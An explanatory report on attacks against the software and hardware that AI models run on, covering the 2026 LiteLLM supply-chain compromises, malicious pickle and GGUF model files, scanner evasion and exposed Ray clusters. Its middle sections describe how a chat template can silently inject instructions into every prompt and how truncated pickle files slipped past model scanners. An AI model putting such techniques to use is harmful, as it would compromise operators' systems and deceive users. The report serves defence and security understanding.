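# Attacks on the hardware and software that AI systems depend on

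## What does an AI system run on?

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a file of learned numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. To answer a question, the model needs software to load the file, processors to do the arithmetic, memory to hold the weights close to those processors, networks to carry the question in and the answer out, and a building with enough electricity and cooling to keep the machines running. The company that offers the chatbot usually buys or rents most of the hardware and installs much of the software from public sources.

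An attacker can target any of these dependencies. An intruder who gains access to the right machine can copy or change the weights, or switch the machine off, without sending the chatbot any messages.

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems by Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), divides an AI system's dependencies into three broad layers: application, software and hardware. A taxonomy from the University of Oxford and the company Plexal, outlined in GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, also includes data flows and the settings in which organisations deploy a model. A finer division helps in following an attack, and the easiest way to get one is to trace a single question through the system.

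### One question, there and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot, their phone or laptop encrypts it and sends it over the network to the operator's data centre. There, a program called a gateway usually handles it first. The gateway checks the sender's account or key, enforces usage limits and picks the model that should answer. It generally has to decrypt the message to do this, so prompts and replies pass through it in readable form. It often also stores the keys to other services. This makes gateways a good target, and attackers have already slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway.

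The next component is the inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests to it. Red Hat's *What is vLLM?*, an introduction to one open-source example, distinguishes the server itself, which manages network traffic, from the inference engine, which speeds up the computation. In the system that NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow* describes, a frontend validates the request, puts it in the conversational format the model requires, and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates.

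Infomaniak, a hosting company, traces the rest of the path through vLLM. The request passes from the server to a separate engine process, where a scheduler decides when to run it. The engine gives the request some cache memory, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far so that the processor doesn't have to recompute them. The processor makes one pass through the model and produces one token, which goes back to the user. The engine repeats this for each new token, hundreds of times for a reply of a few paragraphs.

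A GPU (graphics processing unit) does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Large models often need several. In one example from vLLM's documentation, a server with four GPUs runs six processes: one that takes requests, one engine, and a worker for each GPU. In another example, a server with eight GPUs runs 17. These processes constantly send each other messages, and someone has to decide which messages a process should accept without checking.

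The layers below the engine are less visible. A worker calls a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source library for writing out a model's mathematics, and the framework calls smaller libraries tuned to a particular chip. Those libraries pass the work to the driver, through which the operating system controls the GPU. The driver sends commands to the GPU's firmware, which is software stored in the device that starts and controls it at a level below the operating system. The chip then does the multiplication. The weights and the user's conversation sit in the GPU's own memory. Large data-centre accelerators (GPUs and other chips built for AI) use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, while workstation cards mostly use cheaper GDDR memory.

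AI hardware needs electrical power. The research institute Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 700 watts. It estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the AI hardware sold worldwide by January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

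### What training adds

Training, the process that produces the weights, uses the same chips, drivers and firmware, but the machines depend more on one another. When a chatbot server crashes, another can take over its users. In standard training, each GPU does its share of the work, then all of them exchange results and update the weights before any can start the next step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on 504 GPUs, describes hundreds of them working in lockstep for weeks. One broken machine can therefore stop all the rest, and this becomes more likely as machines are added. If a server breaks down once a year on average, a thousand of them in lockstep will stop about every nine hours.

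Meta's training run for Llama 3 stopped every three hours on average over 54 days, more than 400 times in all, according to *GoCkpt* (2025). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by engineers from Meta and elsewhere, found that fully synchronous training on around 100,000 GPUs made progress only 44% of the time. Restarting only the affected group of machines while the others kept training raised this to 80%. These were ordinary failures, not attacks, but they give some idea of how little it takes to stop a run.

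Training runs can survive interruptions because the software regularly saves a checkpoint. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, lists its contents as the weights, the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights at each step) and the seeds of the random-number generators. These let the run resume from the last checkpoint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends saving every five to ten minutes on a cluster of 512 GPUs, first to a fast drive inside the server and then to shared or cloud storage, and keeping the last three copies.

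If a training run saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, a crash loses at most ten minutes of work plus the time to restart. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage must therefore keep causing failures or destroy the checkpoints too. But checkpoints also give attackers more opportunities to steal the model, because each one holds a full copy of the weights on storage that many machines can reach. An operator that kept only the last three checkpoints, saved ten minutes apart, would have no clean copy left if it failed to notice a corrupted model for half an hour.

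Training also needs data storage that can supply all the machines at once. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a 102-billion-parameter model whose start-up took over eight hours because processes were competing for access to the data files.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality, one of three properties that security engineers use to sort harms, means that only authorised people can read something. For AI, the most obvious breach is theft of the model's weights. The thief can then run the model without paying to train it, and the owner may not notice because the original weights stay in place. Prompts also need confidentiality, since people put medical records and company plans into them.

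A system has integrity if nobody has changed it without permission, so tampering with a model's weights breaches its integrity. This can be hard to detect because no engineer can read billions of numbers and spot the wrong one, and the model still answers, perhaps slightly worse or wrongly on one subject. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. A halted training run is a loss of availability even if every file is intact. Confidentiality, integrity and availability can conflict. For example, extra copies of a checkpoint protect a run against interruption but give a thief more places to look.

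In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) lists seven data components that need protection: training data, testing data, the models themselves, their architectures, their weights, and the interfaces and developer kits through which other software uses them. He says policymakers once focused on training data and now focus on weights, which he thinks could lead to unbalanced rules.

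### Why control of a lower layer usually wins

Privilege is what a program or person is allowed to do on a machine. For example, an ordinary program can read only its own memory, while the operating system can read every program's memory. A trust boundary is a line where data or commands pass between parties that have no reason to rely on each other, so the receiver should check what arrives. The gateway is on one such boundary, and another lies between two customers who rent parts of the same server.

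Banerjee and colleagues describe four levels of attacker access. The lowest is remote access, which any chatbot user has. The second is privileged software access, such as an administrator's. The third is digital hardware access, which includes reading a chip's performance counters or placing a program on the victim's machine. The highest is physical access. The ranking is slightly imprecise, since a customer who merely shares a server with the victim is classed as having hardware access but controls much less than the server's administrator. Banerjee and colleagues also list the parties whose honesty may matter, which are hardware manufacturers, platform owners, software developers, and the owners of the model, the training data and the prompts. A hospital that sends records to a chatbot in a rented data centre relies on most of these parties.

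A check at one layer depends on the layers beneath it. For example, to detect changes to a model's weights, the inference server can compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the correct value. But the server gets the file's contents from the operating system. Even if the server works correctly, an attacker who controls the operating system can pass the check and still run an altered model, either by supplying the clean file for the check and loading another into the GPU, or by changing the weights in memory after the check.

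A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, can normally read the memory of the operating systems above it. Firmware on the main board runs before the hypervisor and the operating systems, and can alter what they load. Some network cards, called data processing units (DPUs), have their own processor and operating system, and an attacker who controls one may be able to tamper with the server's memory.

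| Layer | Usual supplier | What control of it puts within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Internet carriers, cloud companies | The connection; the size and timing of encrypted messages |
| Gateway | Open-source projects, cloud companies | Prompts, replies, access keys |
| Inference server | Open-source projects, GPU makers | Prompts, replies, the weights in use |
| Framework and libraries | Open-source projects, GPU makers | The same, because they run inside the server's processes |
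| Operating system and driver | Operating-system vendors, GPU makers | Ordinarily, every program and file on the server |
| Firmware | Makers of the server and its devices | Whatever the device handles; on the main board, the operating system as it starts |
| Chip | Chip designers and contract manufacturers | The values that the chip computes |
| Memory | Memory makers | Weights and conversations while in use |
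| Power and cooling | Utilities, building operators | Whether the machines run |

The rule has exceptions, including two at the ends of the table. A network carrier handles every message but cannot read the encrypted ones, because only the sender and recipient have the keys. A utility can stop the whole data centre but cannot open a file in it. Confidential computing aims to provide protection like that of network encryption inside the server, using hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while it is processed. Users then have to trust the chip and its maker instead of the operator.

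### Attacks through the model's inputs

Much of the public discussion of AI security concerns prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, or poisoned training data that teaches it bad behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues call these algorithmic attacks. These attacks work through the model's inputs and outputs, whatever machine it runs on. This report covers attacks on the surrounding software and hardware, which Banerjee and colleagues call system attacks.

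The distinction matters mainly because the defences differ. Sherman finds that established measures, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption, would deal with many risks to AI data. They do little against poisoned training data, which can arrive by the normal route from a legitimate source, so someone has to filter the data itself. Conversely, even if a model resists every malicious prompt, a thief can still copy its weights from a storage server.

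An attacker may combine software and hardware weaknesses. Banerjee and colleagues sketch a chain in which a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library. The bug makes the machine read certain rows of memory over and over, which flips bits in neighbouring rows that hold the model's weights (an effect called Rowhammer). The model then gives wrong answers. The chain illustrates how known weaknesses could fit together, and each link would have to work on the particular machine being attacked.

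### How few suppliers there are

At some layers, almost everyone buys from the same handful of companies. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's estimates of January 2026, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. By number of chips, Nvidia's lead is smaller and shrinking. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecast that Nvidia would account for 35.1% of units in 2027 and Google for 30.9%; its growth rates imply about 49% for Nvidia in 2026. DIGITIMES has since lowered Nvidia's 2027 figure to 33.1%, citing tighter US export rules and large customers' growing use of their own chips, according to United Daily News (聯合新聞網) in *Alarm bells for Nvidia's dominance* (2026).

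Units and capacity measure different things, because chips vary a lot in power and old ones stay in service. The estimates are also rough, with most of Epoch AI's ranges spanning a factor of about two. The market is different in China, where Nvidia had 34% of accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

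Advanced memory is even more concentrated. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three makers of HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK hynix's share was 64% a year earlier, so market share does shift, but only among these three. The wider market for DRAM, the general type of memory that includes HBM, has a fourth sizeable supplier, China's CXMT, which had 9% in the third quarter according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

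Most chip designers own no factories and rely on contract manufacturers to make their chips. Taiwan's TSMC had 75% of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 65% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC 5%. For the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5%, close to Counterpoint's 73%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Both firms' counts include chips for phones and other products, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips.

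An operator that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's no longer depends on Nvidia's drivers and firmware. It still depends on much of the same supply chain, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all draw on the same pools of advanced chipmaking, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, which Epoch AI tracks for these four companies. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

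A security flaw in a shared component is present in every copy. An attacker who works for months to find a flaw in one driver can use it against every operator that runs the same version. Backups may help less than their owners expect. For example, a company that rents from two cloud providers in case one fails may get the same GPU model and firmware from both. Open-source packages spread even more easily because anyone can install them for free.

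But a widely used product also gets more scrutiny than an obscure one, and one fix from its maker can protect thousands of customers if they install it. Market share also overstates the danger from any one flaw, because the flaw may affect only one generation of chip or one setting. Two operators with identical GPUs can differ in their firmware versions, who shares their servers, and which services they leave open to the internet.

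## Can a software package or model file carry an attack?

Attackers have hidden malicious code in both software packages and model files. In 2026, they twice hid it in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, and people and automatic installers downloaded the code tens of thousands of times before anyone removed it.

### How an installer chooses what to run

An AI company writes only a small part of the software it runs. Much of the rest comes from package registries, which are public collections of software components that install automatically. Python, the language of most AI software, has a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript has npm. Anyone can upload a package to PyPI, which gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

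Each package lists the other packages it needs, called its dependencies, usually with a range of acceptable versions. Suppose a developer uses pip, Python's standard installer, to install a tool that helps build chatbots. The tool needs LiteLLM, version 1.80 or later. LiteLLM needs a library for sending web requests, which needs another for checking certificates. Pip reads each list, looks for a set of versions that satisfies them all, and by default takes the newest that fit. A request for one package may therefore install dozens.

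Nobody approves these choices, and they can change from one day to the next. If LiteLLM publishes version 1.81 on Tuesday, the same command that fetched 1.80 on Monday will fetch 1.81. Many companies run such commands automatically every time they build or test their software.

Installed code has the same permissions as whoever runs it. Python doesn't isolate packages from one another, so a package that draws progress bars can read the same files and passwords as the program that uses it. On a developer's laptop, those may include the keys to the company's cloud account, and on a build server, the keys the company uses to publish its own software.

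Some packages run code during installation, and most run it when a program loads them. Python also reads certain files every time it starts, so a package that plants one can run code even if no program uses the package. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, Python's developers have discussed this risk for years but have kept the feature because legitimate software relies on it.

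An early attack on AI software exploited the way installers match packages by name. In December 2022, the test versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's maintainers kept in their own registry. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. For five days, it collected files from users' home folders, including the keys they used to log in to other machines, and sent them to an outside server. The maintainers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. The ordinary releases were unaffected.

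### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to connect to over 100 AI services and, like many gateways, often holds the keys to them. The cloud security company Wiz found it in 36% of the cloud environments in its data (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026).

The March attack began with a different program, Trivy, an open-source scanner made by Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it automatically. A scanner needs to read most of what it checks, so it often has access to passwords and keys.

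In late February, an intruder stole an access token, which works like a password for a program, from Trivy's build system. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The intruder could therefore have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials, according to an Aqua statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

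On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP took over Trivy's plug-in for GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code and build their releases. Trend Micro found that the group had pointed 76 of the plug-in's 77 version labels at malicious code. The code stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

LiteLLM used Trivy to check its own software. LiteLLM's script always installed the newest version of Trivy, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, and its build system ran a malicious one. This let the attackers steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI without changing the public source code.

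Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when the LiteLLM gateway started. Version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, also ran it whenever Python started. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the targets as cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and the settings where programs often keep secrets. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories of secret, including cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services. The malware also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and installed a backdoor that let the attackers send more code.

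Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack by accident while testing a code editor plug-in that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malware started so many processes that it disrupted his machine. Trend Micro thinks that without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. When someone reported the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the owner's account closed the report and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

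Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI, which runs the registry, says two hours and 32 minutes, and Trend Micro says about three hours. Wiz puts the upload at about 8:30 and the quarantine at 11:25. PyPI is in the best position to know, and Wiz's times fit PyPI's figure fairly well. Anyone who checks for the malware only from 10:39 onward could miss earlier installations. The search scripts on LiteLLM's own page start at 8:00.

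PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. At its normal rate of 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, LiteLLM would have had roughly 260,000 installs while the malware was online. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installs were set to fetch the newest version instead of a fixed one.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since one company's build servers may download a package hundreds of times a day. Better evidence came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations.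 OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also mentions 434,000 software pipelines. None of these figures is a count of confirmed break-ins. A company's domain can appear in stolen data even if the thieves never used its credentials.

### October 2026: the real pipeline publishes malware

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade-press report, describes signed software images, releases from a private repository, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. LiteLLM also replaced its long-lived PyPI token with Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that gives an approved build system a short-lived credential for each release.

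The attackers got around all this with a key that LiteLLM itself had leaked. On 27 May, someone at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Colleagues quickly spotted the mistake, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes what happened next, based on LiteLLM's own investigation. On 10 October, more than four months after the leak, an unknown attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed a token only to propose changes to code, but this one gave full control over every repository. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers who could manage releases.

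On 21 October, the attacker switched off the protections on LiteLLM's release code and pointed the release process at a copycat repository owned by "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". Releases normally needed approval from the special account on the office device, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to ship bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it, then deleted the records of the run.

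LiteLLM first suspected that the tokens had leaked through its log files. In its full investigation, published two days after the attack, it attributed the leak to the uncancelled key instead.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. It also went out as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and that was available until 14:20. Like version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started. It collected cloud and developer credentials, saved browser logins, and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the gateway's database of keys to AI services, though Help Net Security notes that the attempt doesn't prove the attackers got them.

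Wiz used public PyPI statistics to estimate about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). By then, LiteLLM normally had about 23 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket. That rate equals about 237,000 downloads in 104 minutes, so roughly a fifth of downloads fetched the malicious version, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have set their projects to use a fixed version after the first attack. But the two estimates come from different sources, and traffic varies with the time of day.

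About four and a half hours after the first thefts, Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models they could reach. Wiz connects this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account. In a few cases the attackers also looked up the victims' user accounts and access keys.

### Model files that run code

A model file can carry an attack because some file formats can hold more than the numbers that make up a model's weights. For years, researchers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. An instruction can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands, so opening a malicious pickle file is much like installing a malicious package.

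PyTorch's standard format for saved models uses pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default accepted only a short list of pickle instructions needed to load weights. Users of earlier versions could turn this restriction on, but in April 2025 the maintainers disclosed a flaw in those versions that let a specially made file run code despite it. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

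Safetensors, a file format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores a model's weights without any instructions to run. The file starts with a table that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The software that loads the file reads the table, checks that the positions are valid and copies the weights into memory. The file has no way to make the software call a function. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed safetensors in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

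A model on Hugging Face is usually a folder of files, and the safetensors format protects only the weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which can do anything a package can if the user agrees to run it. Many also include a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, puts the template in the same file as the weights.

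A malicious template in a model file may be able to run commands on the machine if the software fails to confine it. In 2024 a researcher found this flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, and the maintainers fixed it by restricting what templates could do.

Even a confined template processes every message sent to the model. It could, for example, add a hidden instruction to recommend a particular website whenever someone asks where to download a program. The user would see only the question and the answer. Testing the weights would not reveal the attack, because the weights would be normal.

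Malicious chat templates turned up in GGUF files on Hugging Face in November 2026. This shows that the threat has moved beyond demonstrations, though it may be that no one loaded the files.

### How well model scanners work

Hugging Face and several security companies scan uploaded models for malicious code. Many scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them, and compare the functions the file would call with a list of dangerous ones. This catches careless attackers, but Python software contains a huge number of functions, and a harmless-looking one may call a dangerous one.

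Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, looked for gaps in the scanners that check model files for malicious code. They found 22 ways in which five widely used AI frameworks could load a pickle-based model, and existing scanners missed 19 of them completely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Malicious files built on these functions got past nearly every scanner, and 89% got past even the best one. Experts trying to beat the scanners ran these tests in a laboratory, so the figures reflect what a skilled attacker could do rather than the average malicious upload.

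Real attackers have also evaded scanners. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and deliberately broken them partway through. Python carries out pickle instructions one by one, so the malicious code at the start ran before Python reached the damage. The scanner was designed for complete files and failed to read these properly.

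Another approach is to restrict what each model may do while loading. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) describes a tool that analyzes the software a model was made for and works out which functions a legitimate file would need. The tool blocked every malicious model in tests but loaded only about 80% of the harmless ones. A company using it would have to decide what to do about the other 20%, and staff in a hurry might turn the protection off. The paper also reports that about 45% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, so switching everyone to safetensors will take time.

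Malicious models seem to be rare, which makes scanning harder. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked more than 705,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. The true number may be higher, since their tool may have missed some. A scanner that caught all 91 but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless models would raise about 7,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 70 would be real.

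### Testing the defences against the LiteLLM attacks

A developer can pin a dependency, which means naming the exact version to install. Pinning protected many users in both attacks. For instance, LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in March because it used pinned packages. But LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, which is how the attackers got in.

A version label can be a weak pin, because its owner may be able to move it. Projects that had pinned Trivy's plug-in by label could still get malicious code after TeamPCP moved 76 labels. In October, the Docker label "main-stable" pointed to malware for over two hours. A stronger pin includes the file's hash, which the installer checks before installing. PyPI recommends lock files, which record a hash for every package in a project, including indirect dependencies. But a hash only shows that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded it, so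 a developer who updated a lock file during the attack would have recorded the malware's hash.

Signing is meant to prove where software came from. The publisher signs a release with a secret key, and users check the signature with a matching public key. Signing could have helped in March, but only if LiteLLM had already been signing its packages and users had been checking the signatures. The attackers had a token for uploading to PyPI, but that token alone would not have let them produce a valid signature.

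Signing did not stop the October attack. LiteLLM (2026) says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the Docker images carried valid signatures. LiteLLM has since switched to keyless signing, in which the build system proves its identity for each release, so there is no stored long-term key to steal. But an attacker who controls the build system, as this one did, could still get a valid signature.

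In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing all of a model's files together. A signature can show that nobody has swapped the weights or the template since the publisher released the model, but, as with software packages, it cannot show that the publisher is honest or that the publisher's systems had not been compromised.

A provenance record shows which source code and build process produced a release. In the October attack, the record named the copycat repository with the extra hyphen, so anyone who compared that name with the real one could have rejected the release. Because people easily miss a hyphen, it is safer to have a program compare the names and refuse to install the package if they differ. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), written after the March attack, warns about packages that don't match their public source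 code. Comparing the packages with LiteLLM's public code on GitHub would have exposed both attacks, because the malware was in the packages and not in that code.

Short-lived publishing credentials also work better against the first attack than the second. In March, the thieves used a token that kept working for days after they stole it. If it had expired within minutes, they would have had to act while the malicious scanner was running. In October, they didn't need to steal a PyPI credential because they controlled the system that PyPI trusted to request one. The GitHub tokens that gave them this control were long-lived, and one had far broader permissions than it needed.

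| Defence | March: stolen publishing token | October: hijacked release system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with hashes | Safe unless the user updated during the attack | Same |
| Signing | Could have exposed the upload, if LiteLLM had signed its packages and users had checked | Failed, because the real system signed the malware |
| Provenance record | Would have been missing or wrong | Named the copycat repository, so an automatic check could have caught it |
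| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would have made the stolen token much less useful | Bypassed |
| Cancelling leaked keys at once | Could have kept the attackers out of Trivy | Would have blocked the route they used |

Both attacks depended on a credential that someone already knew was at risk. Aqua left a gap while replacing its tokens, and LiteLLM forgot to cancel its key. The several controls that the intruder overcame in the October attack weren't very independent, although LiteLLM first described them that way. The one leaked key led to all the GitHub tokens, and the owner's token could turn off the protections on the code.

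Companies can also reduce the number of packages they install. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official one for the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM works with Mistral's models but was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of installing the package. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components, helps a company find out whether it was using a malicious version.

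### Would waiting a day have helped?

An installer can ignore new versions for a set period, which gives people time to find and remove malicious ones. PyPI recommends this and gives three days as an example. The installer uv already offered such a delay in March, and Willison (2026) reports that pip added one in version 26.1.

An installer set to wait one day before using new releases would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases on PyPI in both March and October. On 24 March, it would have kept using version 1.82.6 or an older one, and PyPI quarantined the malicious versions after two hours and 32 minutes. In October, it would have stayed on version 1.106.2, and PyPI quarantined the malicious release in less than two hours. The delay would also have avoided a malicious version of telnyx, another package that attackers poisoned in March, which was online for three hours and 42 minutes.

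Pip's delay setting doesn't apply to Docker images, so a company that automatically downloaded LiteLLM's newest image in October could still have been infected. The setting also would not have stopped LiteLLM's build system from installing the malicious Trivy, because Trivy came through a different installer.

Waiting also works only if somebody finds the malware in time. In March, the discovery depended on a bug in the malware and on McMahon having installed it. If everyone had waited a day, he would not have installed it that morning and the malware might have been discovered later. In October, by contrast, several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). Their checks of new packages don't depend on customers installing them first. But a more careful attacker could write malware that stays inactive for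 a week, which would make a one-day delay useless.

The main drawback of delaying updates is that urgent security fixes are delayed too. Suppose LiteLLM publishes a fix at noon on Monday. Attackers study it to find the flaw and start exploiting that flaw at six that evening. A company that updates immediately is safe from this attack. One that waits a day is vulnerable for 18 hours, until noon on Tuesday, and one that waits three days is vulnerable for 66 hours.

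Waiting a day before installing new releases can also delay fixes for ordinary bugs. In September 2026, a fault in LiteLLM 1.100.0 repeatedly crashed one large customer's gateways over three days. LiteLLM released a repaired version on 9 September, but a strict one-day wait would have kept the customer on the broken version until the 10th, unless it went back to an older one. The wait wouldn't have kept the faulty version out either, because the crashes started two days after LiteLLM declared it stable.

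PyPI's answer is to allow exceptions to the delay. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating software, skip it by default for security fixes, and developers can skip it manually for a specific version. In the Monday example, a company that made an exception within an hour would have the fix by one o'clock, five hours before the attacks began. But someone has to notice the warning and check that the fix is real, because an attacker who had taken over a project could announce a fake urgent fix.

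## How exposed are the services that run AI models?

A company that installs only clean packages still has to run them as services that other machines can connect to. Many of these services don't require a password, because their developers expected only trusted machines on a private network to reach them. If someone connects one to the internet, strangers can use it, and criminals have been using such exposed services for years.

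### Software built for a private network

Running a model for many users requires several kinds of programs besides the inference server. On a large cluster, a job scheduler decides which machine runs which task. Each task usually runs in a container, which starts a program from a package such as a Docker image and gives it a restricted view of the machine. Monitoring tools read each GPU's temperature, memory use and errors so engineers can spot a failing chip before it stops a training run.

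These programs constantly send each other commands. A scheduler, for instance, must be able to start a program on any machine in the cluster. Because a firewall keeps outsiders off a private network, developers often leave out passwords and encryption, which take work to set up.

This arrangement breaks easily. Suppose a researcher rents a server with eight GPUs and wants to see the scheduler's control page from home. The quickest way is to let the scheduler accept connections from any address, but then anyone who finds the server can start programs on it. Automated scanners search the whole internet for such services, so keeping the server's address secret doesn't help much.

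A private network also fails to protect the services on it if an attacker gets inside by another route, such as a poisoned software package on an employee's laptop. Counts of services open to the internet therefore leave out those that an attacker could reach only from inside the network.

In *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a Tencent security laboratory, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say that individuals and small teams with little security expertise operate much of the software that runs AI models. They think the worst risks are usually mundane, such as a stranger using expensive processors without logging in, or a configuration file that exposes access keys. Ordinary security scanners often miss these problems because they don't recognise the software. A scanner designed for version numbers like 2.3.1 may also misjudge whether a copy of the inference program llama.cpp has the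 latest fix, because its releases use build numbers such as b7824.

### Services without a login

Ray, an open-source system maintained by the company Anyscale, spreads Python programs over a cluster of machines. Users send it programs, called jobs, and Ray starts each one wherever there is room. By default, Ray does not check who sent a job, so anyone who can connect to the job service can run code on the cluster and reach whatever models, data and keys the cluster's own jobs can reach.

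The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists this flaw as CVE-2023-48022. Cyberwarzone's *ShadowRay 2.0* explains that Anyscale left it unpatched because it considered the behaviour a design decision. This was partly reasonable, since Ray's purpose is to run other people's code. But Ray is meant to run trusted code on an isolated network, and many operators did not isolate it.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters since September 2023. In November 2025, it described a second campaign, which it believes a different group carried out. By then it could see more than 200,000 Ray servers on the internet, according to CyberScoop. Oligo had confirmed only some of them as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers), so the figure is best read as an upper limit on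 the number of victims.

The second group mainly used the stolen processors to mine cryptocurrency. It also ran a tool that overloads websites with connections, possibly to disable rival miners. Oligo found evidence that the group could have been active since September 2024, over a year before the report.

Anyscale offers a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to outsiders. Operators can also put Ray behind a firewall and add a login in front of its control page. Ray 2.52.0 introduced login by token but left it off by default, and that default now has its own CVE number. The cloud security company Aviatrix lists both flaws with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

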